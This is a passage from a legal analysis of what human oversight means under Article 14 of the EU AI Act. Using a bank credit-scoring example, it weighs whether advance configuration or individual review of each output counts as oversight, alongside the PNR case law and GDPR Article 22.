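| | Analyst, who set the threshold once | Risk manager, who revises it monthly | Duty manager, who can stop the system today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Great on the day of the choice, none now | Over future decisions | Over today's decisions, but only by stopping them all |
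| Epistemic access | Test results from before launch | Rates and totals, up to a month late | Whatever the control screen shows |
| Self-control | Time to think | Time to think, but repetitive work | Must stay alert when nothing is happening |
| Fitting intentions | Must care about applicants' losses as well as the bank's | Must also want to keep looking for problems | Must be willing to halt lending at the bank's expense |

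On the day she chose the threshold, the analyst may have met all four conditions for the risks she could foresee. If the test results showed that the system overstated the risk of people with irregular incomes, she had the power to delay the launch until the provider fixed it, or to send those applicants to a loan officer. She also did not need to stay alert for hours or react in seconds. She has neither the knowledge nor the power to act on a risk that appears later, such as one caused by a change in the economy.

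Her good performance on the day does not make her an overseer. Sterz and colleagues note that their conditions could apply to many roles in developing and using AI, and that the conditions are better for judging whether oversight is effective than for deciding whether something is oversight. They describe oversight as supervising a system, and include adjusting parameters among the ways a supervisor can influence it. The risk manager clearly supervises the system in this sense, but the analyst does not, now that she has left.

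The risk manager's main weakness is delay. If a data fault begins the day after his review, the system could process about 43,000 applications before he looks again. Correcting the threshold then helps only later applicants, unless the bank also lets him reopen old cases. His judgment of risk may also come to match the system's scores. Baum and Laux give the example of an intensive care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has gradually adapted to the software's predictions. A risk manager who learned the job from credit scores might find nothing odd in a refusal that an experienced loan officer would question.

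Overseers who review logs can also struggle to stay motivated. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant in a statistics course. The assistant served 159 students, and each tutor was to review at least five conversations a week and give feedback on the AI's answers. Faas and colleagues class this as asynchronous oversight. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. After the researchers redesigned the interface, the tutors liked being able to filter conversations and share them with one another, but remained unsure whether their work mattered.

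This was partly because of how the course was set up. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first and used it only once to update the assistant. The study covered eight tutors in a single course, which is too few to show how common the problem is. The risk manager has one advantage, because he can see the refusal rate change when he changes the threshold. But unless the bank lends to a random sample of refused applicants, he could revise the threshold every month for years without knowing whether he was improving it.

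The duty manager can act fastest, but stopping the system is a crude measure. On the earlier figures, the bank accepts 8,200 good payers in a five-day week, so stopping the system for a day would delay about 1,640 loans to people who would repay them. If the duty manager's bonus depends on the number of loans, she has a reason to wait. Having to justify the decision could also make her more careful or more reluctant. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after overriding a system may leave a wrong output alone if they cannot explain their doubts.

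She also needs to know when to stop it. Suppose a supplier's data feed fails one morning and the system reads every applicant's income as zero. If her screen shows the refusal rate jumping from 15% to 60%, she can stop the system that morning. If the bank sends refusal rates only to the risk manager, in monthly logs, she won't know that she should stop the system, even though she has the power to.

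## Whether oversight can take place before use begins

Suppose the analyst who chose the threshold of 600 had stayed at the bank and kept the power to change it. A lawyer could still object that she was not overseeing anything on the day she chose it, because the system had not yet processed a single application. The objection runs as follows:

1. Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use".
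2. People configure a system and approve its deployment before that period begins.
3. So configuration and deployment approval are not oversight in the sense of Article 14.

If the argument is sound, the broad reading is wrong because it treats those two activities as sufficient for oversight. The runtime reading would also need correcting, because it counts them as one part of oversight.

### What the words "in use" require

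The premises do not fully support this conclusion. Article 14(1) specifies when oversight must be possible, but it does not rule out oversight at other times. A rule that restaurants must let inspectors into the kitchen during opening hours would work the same way. An inspection before the restaurant opens would still be an inspection, but a restaurant that allowed inspections only then would break the rule.

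To show that advance choices are never oversight, the lawyer would need a further premise that paragraph 1 does not contain. The premises do support the weaker conclusion that a system does not comply if people can influence it only before use. That is enough to reject the broad reading, at least where nobody can monitor the system or step in later.

A defender of the broad reading might reply that paragraph 1 is about design. The software company has to supply a system that people can oversee in use, which it does by including logs and a stop button, but nothing in the paragraph obliges the bank to read the logs. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an In Principle commentary by Krzysztof Wojdyło of the law firm Wardyński & Partners, calls this gap "an essential defect of the AI Act". Read literally, Article 26(2) specifies only whom a deployer must choose to oversee the system, not whether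 anyone has to oversee it. Wojdyło drafts a sentence to fill the gap, which would require deployers to ensure effective oversight during the period of deployment.

He nevertheless concludes that deployers have this duty. The provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow the instructions. Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and describe how they will carry out oversight, which would be strange if oversight were optional.

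The Act's drafting history gives the opposing view some support. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that deployers with control over a system be required to implement human oversight in accordance with Article 14. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) reports that the negotiators dropped this proposal and kept only the requirements for overseers now in Article 26(2). A bank could argue that lawmakers considered an express duty and rejected it. But that reading would allow the bank to buy a system with a well-designed stop button and assign nobody to use it. Wojdyło's reading is more plausible because Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to people, which an unused stop button does not do.

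### Changes made during use

People can configure a system during its use as well as before it. If the analyst chose a threshold of 600 in January, the bank went live in March and the risk manager raised the threshold to 620 in June, the June change falls within the period of use. This is so even if he made it at midnight, when no applications were coming in, because paragraph 1 refers to a period and not to each moment of processing. The risk committee can also narrow or withdraw its approval at any time. The timing argument therefore applies only to the first threshold and the first approval.

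It is more natural to count the period of use from the bank's own first use than from the product's first deployment anywhere, which is the starting point Baum and Laux use for the provider's runtime. Under their starting point, the analyst's January choice could count as oversight too, but only if another bank already used the product. If her bank was the first customer, the same choice would not count. Article 14(2) also refers to risks that may emerge when someone uses the system, and the bank's applicants face no such risks in January.

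Under Article 14(2), a change made during use is oversight only if it aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the risk manager raises the threshold because the bank wants to lend less this quarter, he is not exercising oversight. The UK police chiefs changed their match threshold twice while the software was in use. They raised it because of bias and lowered it to recover investigative leads, so only the increase was aimed at reducing such risks.

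The bank could also get around the timing argument fairly easily. It could process 500 applications in a two-week trial, then hold a meeting and confirm the threshold of 600. Committee members who study the 500 results before voting are monitoring the system, even if they leave the threshold unchanged, but those who vote without looking at the results are not. Timing matters mainly because people normally cannot see how a system treats real applicants until it has processed some of their applications.

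### Measures built in before sale

The broad reading relies most heavily on Article 14(3), which allows oversight measures to consist entirely of those that the provider identifies and builds into the system "before it is placed on the market or put into service". If the only measures come before use, it seems that oversight can also take place before use.

However, "before" refers to when the provider must do its work, not when anyone oversees the system. This is clearest for measures that the deployer carries out. The software company must identify these before sale too, but a loan officer who checks every score within 20 points of the threshold does so while the system is in use. It would be odd if "before" applied only to the preparation of these measures, but to the oversight itself when the provider builds a measure in. A stop button, for example, is a built-in measure, but pressing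 it is useful only once the system is running.

Some built-in measures work without human involvement at runtime, such as the rule that the system returns no score when income data are missing. Paragraph 3 does not require a person to operate the measure, so a provider could argue that this rule is itself oversight and that enough such rules would satisfy the whole Article.

Paragraph 4 is the main obstacle to that argument. It begins "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", so it also applies to a provider that relies only on built-in measures. That provider must still enable the people assigned to oversight to monitor the system and intervene in its operation. The missing-income rule enables neither unless the system also passes the application to a person, or at least records that it produced no score, so that someone can notice if this starts happening hundreds of times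 a day.

The provider could cite the words "as appropriate and proportionate" in paragraph 4 to claim that no monitoring is appropriate for its product. Wojdyło accepts that these words allow the intensity of oversight to vary, so people might check a system with small risks only at intervals, but he warns against using them to justify having none of the listed measures. Griesel and Matschak are stricter. They expect the demands on oversight to be high in general because Article 14 applies only to systems that the law already considers high-risk. On either view, the bank might be able to justify a monthly review but would struggle to justify having no review at all.

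### Recital 73

EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for the articles. Recital 73, on human oversight, contains the wording that best supports the broad reading. It states that people should be able to ensure that a system's impacts "are addressed over the system's lifecycle", which is longer than its period of use. It also calls, where appropriate, for measures that place the system under "in-built operational constraints" that it cannot override.

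The bank's limit of €20,000 per loan could be a constraint of this kind if the software refuses to score larger applications. The threshold of 600 fits the description less well because it determines the system's result more than it restricts what the system may do. The system cannot override the threshold in any case.

But according to the same sentence, the system should also be "responsive to the human operator", and the people assigned to oversight should have the necessary competence, training and authority. These items are joined to the constraint by "and". A system with a firm limit but no way for anyone to intervene would have the constraint but not the responsiveness. "Where appropriate" leaves room to omit an item, but that applies to the constraints as much as to the responsiveness.

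Even a recital that clearly supported the broad reading would not settle the question, because the EU's Court of Justice has held since the 1990s that recitals have no binding force of their own. A court can use a recital to choose between meanings that an article's wording allows, but not to depart from that wording. Recital 73 can therefore support the view that built-in limits belong among the measures of Article 14(3), but it cannot remove the requirement in Article 14(1) that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use.

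The European Commission's short summary above the text of Article 14 has even less authority, since the Commission describes its summaries as not legally binding. The summary places oversight of the systems "during their operation" and includes "built-in safeguards" among the measures. This combination fits the runtime reading, under which a limit set in advance can contribute to oversight without replacing what people do later.

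### Risks that remain after the other requirements

Another argument against counting advance settings as oversight is based on the purpose of oversight. Under Article 14(2), oversight should reduce risks from the use of a system, "in particular where such risks persist" despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. These include Article 9, which requires the provider to manage risks, define metrics and thresholds, and then test the system against them, and Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

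Suppose the software company sets the system's default threshold at 600 because its tests showed the best accuracy at that score. The default then helps the company satisfy Article 15. The risks that persist are, by definition, those that remain with the threshold at 600. If the company also names the threshold as its oversight measure, it counts one safeguard twice and does nothing about those risks.

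"In particular" does not mean "only", so oversight may also address risks that other requirements cover. The same measure can also serve two duties, as when a stop button is part of both the provider's risk management under Article 9 and oversight under Article 14. The Act therefore allows some overlap, but this does not show that a measure which overlaps completely is enough under Article 14.

A better reply is that Articles 9 and 15 bind the provider. They do not determine which threshold the bank chooses or which applicants it excludes, so if those choices count as oversight, they are not being counted twice. Some of them also deal directly with a remaining risk. Suppose the company's tests show that the system overstates the risk of applicants with irregular incomes, and the company cannot correct this before the launch. The bank can configure the system to send all such applicants to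 loan officers. If there are 300 a week and each takes 15 minutes, this requires 75 hours of work a week. The bank has made this choice in advance because of a risk that remained after testing.

Suppose that in the third month a data supplier starts to record parental leave as unemployment, and the scores of new parents fall. Nobody could have chosen a setting for this in January, because nobody knew about it. The purpose stated in Article 14(2) therefore counts against relying on advance settings alone, since these can address only the remaining risks that people already know or can foresee, but it does not exclude everything people do before use.

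According to Griesel and Matschak, the expert group that shaped the EU's early policy on AI thought that intensive testing might compensate for a lack of human oversight. This treats testing as a substitute for oversight, not as a form of it. Article 14(2) does not provide for such a substitution, although a provider could try to justify it under Article 14(3), which requires measures to be in proportion to the risks.

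### From the expert group to the final text

The Commission's first strategy on AI, in 2018, did not use the term "human oversight". The expert group, which the Commission had set up, described the idea in detail in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), after a consultation on a draft had drawn more than 500 comments. Griesel and Matschak set out the three approaches that the group distinguished:

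- Human-in-the-loop: a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group thought this was often neither possible nor desirable.
- Human-on-the-loop: a person can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system's operation.
- Human-in-command: a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it in any particular situation.

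These definitions are broader than Baum and Laux's causal ones and can cover many decisions made before use. When the bank's risk committee approves the system for consumer loans but not for mortgages, it is deciding when and how to use the system. The expert group even included intervention in the design cycle. In both cases, though, it combined the early decision with something that continues afterwards, either monitoring the system's operation or overseeing its overall activity.

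The Commission went further in its White Paper of February 2020, a policy document that prepared the way for the Act. It listed four forms of human oversight. A person could approve each output before it took effect, review outputs afterwards, or monitor the system and intervene in real time. The fourth form was to impose operational constraints in the design phase, as with a driverless car that stops when visibility is poor. The Commission thus counted a limit set in advance as oversight in itself, which makes the White Paper the strongest support for the broad reading in the drafting history. Griesel and Matschak add that such a constraint might hand the decision over to a person, in which case somebody would still have to be available at runtime. The White Paper's lending example illustrated review afterwards. A system could refuse a credit card application immediately, provided that a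 person could later review the refusal.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not repeat this list. Its Article 14(1) already referred to the period in which the system is in use, as the final text does. Built-in constraints appeared in a recital. Griesel and Matschak see the human-in-command approach reflected in what is now Article 14(4)(d), specifically the group's idea of deciding when and how to use a system. That provision covers the decision not to use the system and the power to disregard, override or reverse its output, but it does not mention deciding how to use the system, which is the part of the 2019 definition closest to configuration.

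The later negotiations changed other parts of Article 14. The Commission proposed that overseers fully understand a system's capacities and limitations, Parliament proposed a sufficient understanding, and the final text requires a proper understanding of the relevant ones. Parliament also wanted to put proportionality in paragraph 1, next to the basic duty, but the negotiators moved most of it to paragraph 3. As a result, proportionality qualifies the oversight measures but not the requirement in paragraph 1 for effective oversight during use.

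Lawyers can draw opposite conclusions from this history. The drafters knew that a limit set in advance could be a form of oversight, and they may have left it out of the Article because they had come to think it insufficient. Alternatively, they may have seen no need to mention it because paragraph 3 already covered measures that the provider builds in. The first explanation fits the wording of paragraph 1 better, but none of the negotiating documents these commentators discuss settles the point. The 2019 guidelines still have some influence because, as Wojdyło points out, under recital 7 the rules for high-risk systems should take them into account, but that influence is limited, as it is for any recital.

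### What commentators say about timing

Griesel and Matschak observe that Article 14(1) seems to limit oversight to the period of use, but they think providers should plan the measures at the design stage because so many of them are technical or organisational. They call Article 14's temporal scope comprehensive and conclude that the Act did not adopt approaches that target only the design stage. They worked from the provisional agreement of early 2024, but its phrase about the period of use is the same as in the published Act.

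They also think that oversight ends when someone presses the stop button, because there is no longer an active system to supervise. They treat any later study of the system's records as error analysis. If this is right, it is hard to see how anyone could supervise a system that has not yet started, and choosing the first threshold would be preparation for oversight.

Wojdyło comes closest to accepting the broad reading. He does not rule out that human-in-command oversight alone could be enough for the Article 14(4) ability to intervene in a system or stop it. If the aim is to correct faulty operation for the future, an overseer may need to know only the system's general method, parameters and trends. In his example of a system that decides on pay rises, the overseer checks that the results stay within a defined level of parity and does not study individual decisions. But Wojdyło thinks high-level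 oversight is insufficient for the Article 14(4) ability to disregard, override or reverse an output where the output is irreversible. He recommends human-in-command oversight in every case, supplemented by monitoring of the system's ongoing work.

Even this generous version requires activity during use, because an overseer cannot know the trends in pay rises before the system has awarded any. Under Wojdyło's position, the bank could rely on its monthly risk review for some purposes, but it could not rely on the meeting at which the committee first approved the system.

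Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden University, wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a commentary on the Act published in May 2026. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), she judges whether oversight is effective by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. These criteria would apply to a risk committee as well as to a loan officer. Fink has also pointed out that a "human in the loop" can be an engineer at the training stage, an official who reviews outputs or someone who can press stop. She was describing how loosely people use the phrase, so this does not show that she would accept the engineer as an overseer under Article 14.

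Fink argues that oversight works best when an organisation defines its goals in advance and gives people tasks they can do well. In her view, people are poor at checking the accuracy of an algorithm's outputs but can listen to someone affected by a decision. This supports careful planning before use, but planning cannot replace listening, since an applicant cannot complain about a refusal until the bank has refused her. Fink also warns organisations not to weaken other safeguards because a person is in the loop. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports her concern that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures that nobody in that position could realistically prevent. The paper itself suggests that oversight may need to include reviewing actions afterwards, intervening while they happen and monitoring the system continuously, none of which takes place before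 use.

Some writers are more willing to describe settings as oversight. In Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the economic research institute ZEW, says that oversight at its most basic means being able to intervene or overrule an algorithm's decision, and he includes adjusting the risk settings "depending on the situation". That phrase fits the risk manager, who reacts to what he sees, better than the analyst. Baum and colleagues consider their anticipatory oversight compatible with Article 14 at first sight, but they present it only as a complement to reactive oversight.

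In *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, the law scholar Lena Enqvist (2023) made the timing of oversight one of her three main questions about the Commission's proposal, along with what people must oversee and who must do it. She found gaps in the text and warned against relying too heavily on providers to secure the means of oversight. Her warning is especially relevant to the broad reading, under which measures built in before sale can be enough. A provider that overlooks a risk could then leave a system with no oversight of that risk, and the bank would have no duty to look for it.

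Even if the first threshold can never be sufficient, it matters whether choosing it counts as part of oversight. If it does, the bank must give the choice to someone with the competence, training and authority that Article 26(2) requires. If it is only preparation, the bank could leave the choice to an untrained junior employee, or accept the software company's default, without breaching Article 26(2).

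## Whether a person must examine each output

Suppose the bank accepts that choosing a threshold before launch is not enough, and assigns people to oversee the credit-scoring system while it runs. The risk manager watches the refusal rate and the duty manager can stop the system, but neither opens an applicant's file. If Article 14 requires a person to examine each output, the bank still falls short, because nobody has looked at the individual scores.

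### The power to override "in any particular situation"

This reading rests on the overseer's power under Article 14(4)(d) to disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". To override a wrong score, a person has to know that it is wrong, which the score alone doesn't show. The applicant whose record contains a stranger's unpaid debt scores 590, as a risky applicant might. Unless someone opens her file, nobody will know to override her score. The power to override an output in any situation therefore seems to presuppose that a person examines every output.

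But paragraph 4 requires only that overseers "are enabled" to do these things. Train passengers can pull the emergency brake at any point in the journey without having to decide at every station whether to pull it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, an economic model of liability for failed oversight, similarly reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. Baum and Laux also hold that an overseer can intervene without taking part in every decision.

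Two other details of paragraph 4 support the view that a person need not examine each output. A person can "reverse" only an output that already stands, so the drafters expected some outputs to take effect before anyone objected. Under point (b), overseers are to stay aware of automation bias, "in particular" where a system provides information or recommendations for decisions that people take. That wording implies that other high-risk systems produce outputs on which no person decides, and there would be hardly any such systems if someone had to examine every output.

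For overrides to work, the bank must at least let an overseer open any file, see the score and the main reasons for it, and change the result in time to help the applicant. The bank also needs ways to bring doubtful cases to her, such as complaints, automatic alerts or a random sample. None of these catches every case. Suppose that one refused file in 200 contains somebody else's debt, and that an officer checks 50 of the 1,500 weekly refusals at random. She will find such a file about once every four weeks, and in that time the bank will have refused about 30 people with the same kind of error on their records. The sample can reveal the problem with the data, but most of those 30 people get no help unless the bank then searches for the other affected files.

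Supporters of the output-by-output reading can fairly point to those people. But Article 14 calls for risks to be prevented *or minimised* by measures proportionate to the risk, and does not require every error to be caught.

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" can also require more of an overseer. A court might use a high-risk system to help assess evidence in 20 cases a week. Reading all 20 outputs would take little time, and an error could send someone to prison, so examining each one may well be the only proportionate form of oversight. A provider can also prescribe individual review as a measure for the deployer to carry out. If the software company's instructions require a bank officer to read every refusal, the bank must comply. In these cases the duty to review each output comes from the particular system's risks or instructions, and would not apply to every high-risk system.

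Bauer raises a practical problem with any standard based on ability. An authority can check that the bank has appointed and trained an overseer, but it cannot easily tell whether she would override a bad score. An inspector may prefer the output-by-output reading because signatures on 10,000 decisions are easier to count, but signatures do not show whether anyone thought about the decisions or whether the oversight worked.

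### Two people for each biometric match

EU law is usually explicit when it requires a person to examine every case. The clearest example is Article 14(5), which requires at least two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

Recital 73 calls this an enhanced requirement and justifies it by the serious consequences of a wrong match. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may operate the system. According to the recital, it can be enough for the system to record both checks automatically in its logs.

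Even this rule does not require anyone to examine every output. Suppose a stadium may lawfully use face recognition to find people it has banned, and the system scans 40,000 visitors and reports 30 matches. Two members of staff must each check a match before anyone stops that visitor. Nobody has to check the other 39,970 results, although some banned people may be among them. It would be odd if the general rule required a person to examine every credit score, including those of people who get their loan, when the strictest oversight rule in the Act applies only to results on which someone intends to act.

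Article 14(5) makes better sense if the rest of the Article does not already require a person to examine each output. Its two-person check applies "in addition" to the other measures, so a supporter of the output-by-output reading might argue that it merely raises the number of reviewers from one to two. But in that case the drafters needed only to add a second reviewer. They instead wrote out the whole duty, including the ban on acting before the check and the qualifications of the people who carry it out.

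EU or national law may set aside the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. One person would then still have to examine each match under the output-by-output reading, but under the runtime reading Article 14 would require no individual check at all. That would be an uncomfortable result for police searches, although other safeguards in the Act make it less so. When police search for a person in recorded images, Article 26(10) requires them in many cases to request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, and forbids decisions with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. Here too, the Act expressly regulates how a person may use an individual result.

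### Air passengers and individual review

The EU's rules on passenger data are an especially useful comparison because they combine settings that people choose in advance with individual review. Airlines collect a passenger name record (PNR) for each booking that includes the itinerary, contact information, means of payment and baggage. Under the PNR Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2016/681*, 2016), airlines send these records to a passenger information unit in each member state, which searches them for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

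Before the passengers arrive, software compares their records with police databases or with criteria the unit has set in advance. If it finds a match, Article 6(5) requires the unit to review that match individually "by non-automated means" and decide whether the authorities need to act. Under Article 6(6), the unit may pass on the result only case by case and after this review.

The Belgian human rights organisation Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's version of these rules in 2017, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

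They placed heavy demands on the people who set the criteria. The criteria must target people whom the authorities can reasonably suspect, take account of circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt, and not discriminate, even indirectly. The unit must review the criteria regularly in the light of experience to reduce false matches as far as possible. The bank's risk manager does something similar when he adjusts the threshold after reading the logs, but he has no instruction to make refusing fewer good payers his main aim.

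The CJEU then held that the unit must review each match individually, however well it has chosen the criteria. It did so partly because individual review in 2018 and 2019 showed that the software had wrongly matched at least five out of six of the people it identified. The court concluded that the suitability of the whole system depended essentially on the human check working properly. It also required member states to give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, and the units to keep records of the reviews. If a reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result.

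The judgment also rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review, partly because a reviewer might be unable to find out why such a system had produced a match, which would make the individual review pointless. Advance settings and individual review thus depend on each other in this scheme, because reviewers need criteria they can understand, and whoever sets the criteria needs to know how many matches the reviewers rejected.

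This is awkward for the broad reading, because competent people at the passenger information unit choose the settings carefully and revise them regularly, yet the law does not accept that as a sufficient safeguard. But the directive offers only limited support for the output-by-output reading, since the unit reviews only matches. Article 6 of the directive also states the duty to review them explicitly, which suggests that EU lawmakers know how to write such a duty when they want one, and Article 14(4) of the AI Act contains nothing like it.

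### Whether fundamental rights could fill the gap

An argument from silence depends on the assumption that the lawmakers meant something by the omission. In EU law it has a further weakness, because courts must interpret EU acts as far as possible in conformity with the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The CJEU's press release on the passenger case, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), repeats this rule. If the Charter required a person to review each adverse output, a court could read that duty into Article 14 even though the drafters had left it out.

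The Court has previously imposed requirements that went beyond the wording of a directive. In the passenger case, it extended the requirements for advance criteria to the comparison with databases, which the directive's wording did not cover. Its La Quadrature du Net judgment of October 2020 concerned French intelligence services that analysed phone and internet traffic data automatically. The Court held that someone must individually re-examine every positive result before the authorities take a measure against the person concerned. The EU directive in that case had no equivalent of Article 6(5) of the passenger rules, so the Court derived the duty from the margin of error and from fundamental rights.

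It is uncertain how far this reasoning applies beyond state surveillance. In both cases the authorities searched the data of very large numbers of people who were not suspected of anything, and the Court considered the interference with their privacy serious. A welfare agency that scans every claimant for signs of fraud is in a similar position. If the agency used a high-risk system and most of the system's flags were wrong, a court might well require a person to check each flag before the agency stopped a payment.

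A lender differs in that its customers have applied for something, it is usually a private company, and the Charter applies to it mainly through how courts interpret other laws. The error rate alone distinguishes the two situations less clearly than one might expect. With its threshold at 600, the bank wrongly refuses 800 of the 1,500 people it turns down, or 53%, while at least 83% of the matches among air passengers are false.

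But the lending errors are harder for a reviewer to detect. A reviewer can often establish that a passenger only shares a name with a wanted person. A loan officer can find a debt recorded in the wrong person's file, but most of the 800 have accurate files and belong to a group in which defaults are common, so she cannot tell from the file which of them would have repaid. Individual review is therefore likely to remove a smaller share of the errors in lending than in passenger searches, which weakens the case for making it compulsory for lending.

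A court also has less need to interpret Article 14 as requiring individual review in credit scoring, because another EU law already deals with fully automated refusals.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22(1) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the law's own examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. There are exceptions if the decision

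- is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- is authorised by EU or national law that also provides suitable safeguards; or
- rests on the person's explicit consent.

When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

The leading case on credit scores is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay and sends the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

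The CJEU rejected that division of roles. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application. If a lender "draws strongly" on the score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision by the credit agency.

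The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. The Court also called Article 22(1) a prohibition in principle, which means an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

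Whether a credit score counts as a decision depends largely on how the lender uses it. A Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) notes that the Court relied on a factual finding, that refusals were nearly automatic, to show that SCHUFA's score was a decision. The same score could therefore be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that always follows it, but only information when it goes to a bank that weighs it against other evidence. SCHUFA may not know which kind of bank is receiving the score.

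### The official who only sets the cut-off

The Court's judgment in SCHUFA fits badly with the argument that a bank's refusals are not *solely* automated because an official set the minimum score at 600 points. The Court did not discuss cut-offs, but a score can be too low only in relation to some minimum, which somebody must have chosen. The Court still treated the score as a decision based solely on automated processing.

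The wording of Article 22 also suggests that choosing a cut-off is not enough human involvement. The article concerns a decision about a particular person. The official who chose 600 as the cut-off may have done so months before a given applicant applied, and she decided nothing about that applicant. If her choice were enough, Article 22 would apply to almost nothing, because people choose the settings of every automated system at some point. It would not even cover the automatic refusal of an online application, which is the law's own example. Revising the cut-off each month may be valuable as oversight, but it is still not a decision about a particular applicant.

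A loan refusal falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if a person decides that applicant's case. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, the rules on automated decisions do not apply if a person at the bank decides whether to grant the loan, but that person must actually deliberate, not just appear to.

The two-threshold version of the bank's system automatically refuses the 500 applicants with the highest estimated risk each week, and these refusals clearly fall under Article 22. The Article's wording may also cover the 7,700 automatic acceptances, since a loan contract has legal effects, though people who get their loans have little reason to object.

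The 1,800 cases in the middle band are harder to judge. Suppose the system gives the loan officers a recommendation for each case, and they follow it in 1,780 of them, or 99%. The officers may be accepting recommendations without checking them, or they may be reading every file carefully and finding the recommendation nearly always sensible. The agreement rate would be the same either way, so a court that considered only how often a low score leads to refusal could not tell which was happening. The bank would be in a stronger position if its records showed what else the officers had looked at, or if the officers noted their own view before seeing the recommendation.

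### Exceptions for automated refusals

Article 22 does not require a person to examine every output either. The bank can have someone decide each case, or it can rely on an exception and offer a human review to applicants who ask for one. If one in ten of the 500 automatically refused applicants asks, and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 12.5 hours a week, compared with 125 hours if an officer decided all 500 cases.

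Whether the contract exception is available depends on what "necessary" means. The bank already pays officers to decide 1,800 cases a week, so it would have to explain why it cannot handle another 500. The Austrian data protection authority took a fairly generous view in September 2025, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. An energy supplier had confirmed a consumer's online application, then rejected it about a minute later because of a score from the credit agency KSV1870, with no human involved. The authority accepted that the automated check was necessary for entering into the contract, but reprimanded the supplier for telling the consumer too little.

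The credit agency did worse because its score was itself an automated decision, and it could not use the contract exception without a contract with the consumer. The authority prohibited it from calculating scores about her for automated decisions unless she consented. The software company in the running example may be in the same position as SCHUFA and KSV1870 if it calculates the scores on its own account and sends them to lenders. If it only sells the bank a program that the bank runs itself, the bank makes the automated decisions.

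Germany has since created a national exception for scoring, § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution of Germany's data protection authorities, describes it as a further exception to the ban in Article 22(1). A lender that relies on it still needs a separate legal basis for processing the data. Under the SCHUFA judgment, such national exceptions must also include safeguards against errors and discrimination, and at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to be heard and to challenge the decision. A German bank that meets these conditions can refuse applicants automatically, but it needs staff who can reconsider the refusals.

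### Complying with Article 14 but not with Article 22

The AI Act states that it does not affect the GDPR, so a bank has to comply with both. Suppose a bank's system automatically refuses 500 people a week, and the bank has appointed trained staff who watch for unusual patterns every day, can stop the system at once and can reverse any refusal. The bank has a good claim to comply with Article 14 of the AI Act on the runtime reading. But each refusal breaches Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank cannot show that automatic refusal is necessary for the contract, has no consent and can rely on no national law. Even when the contract exception applies, the bank breaches Article 22(3) if it gives refused applicants no way to reach the staff who could reverse the result.

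Conversely, another bank satisfies Article 22 but would probably fail Article 14. A loan officer studies each application thoroughly and makes up her own mind, so no decision is solely automated. But nobody monitors the system as a whole or knows how to stop it. If a supplier starts to record parental leave as unemployment, each officer may see one or two puzzling scores a month and see no reason for concern.

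Baum and Laux go further and argue that good oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the human presence that Article 22 seems to require, because a perfunctory approval could satisfy the wording of Article 22. Courts and authorities have made that less likely by requiring real deliberation. The two provisions also protect against different problems. Monitoring under Article 14 finds faults that affect many people, while the right to contest a decision under Article 22 helps the woman with the stranger's debt, who knows something about her file that the bank does not.

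This division of labour is a further reason to doubt the output-by-output reading. If Article 14 required someone to examine every credit score, the exceptions in Article 22(2) would be of almost no use to lenders with high-risk systems, since they could never run the fully automated process that the GDPR allows. Lawmakers who wanted to abolish automated lending would probably have said so more plainly than in the words "in any particular situation", although the AI Act could be stricter than the GDPR.

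### Later cases

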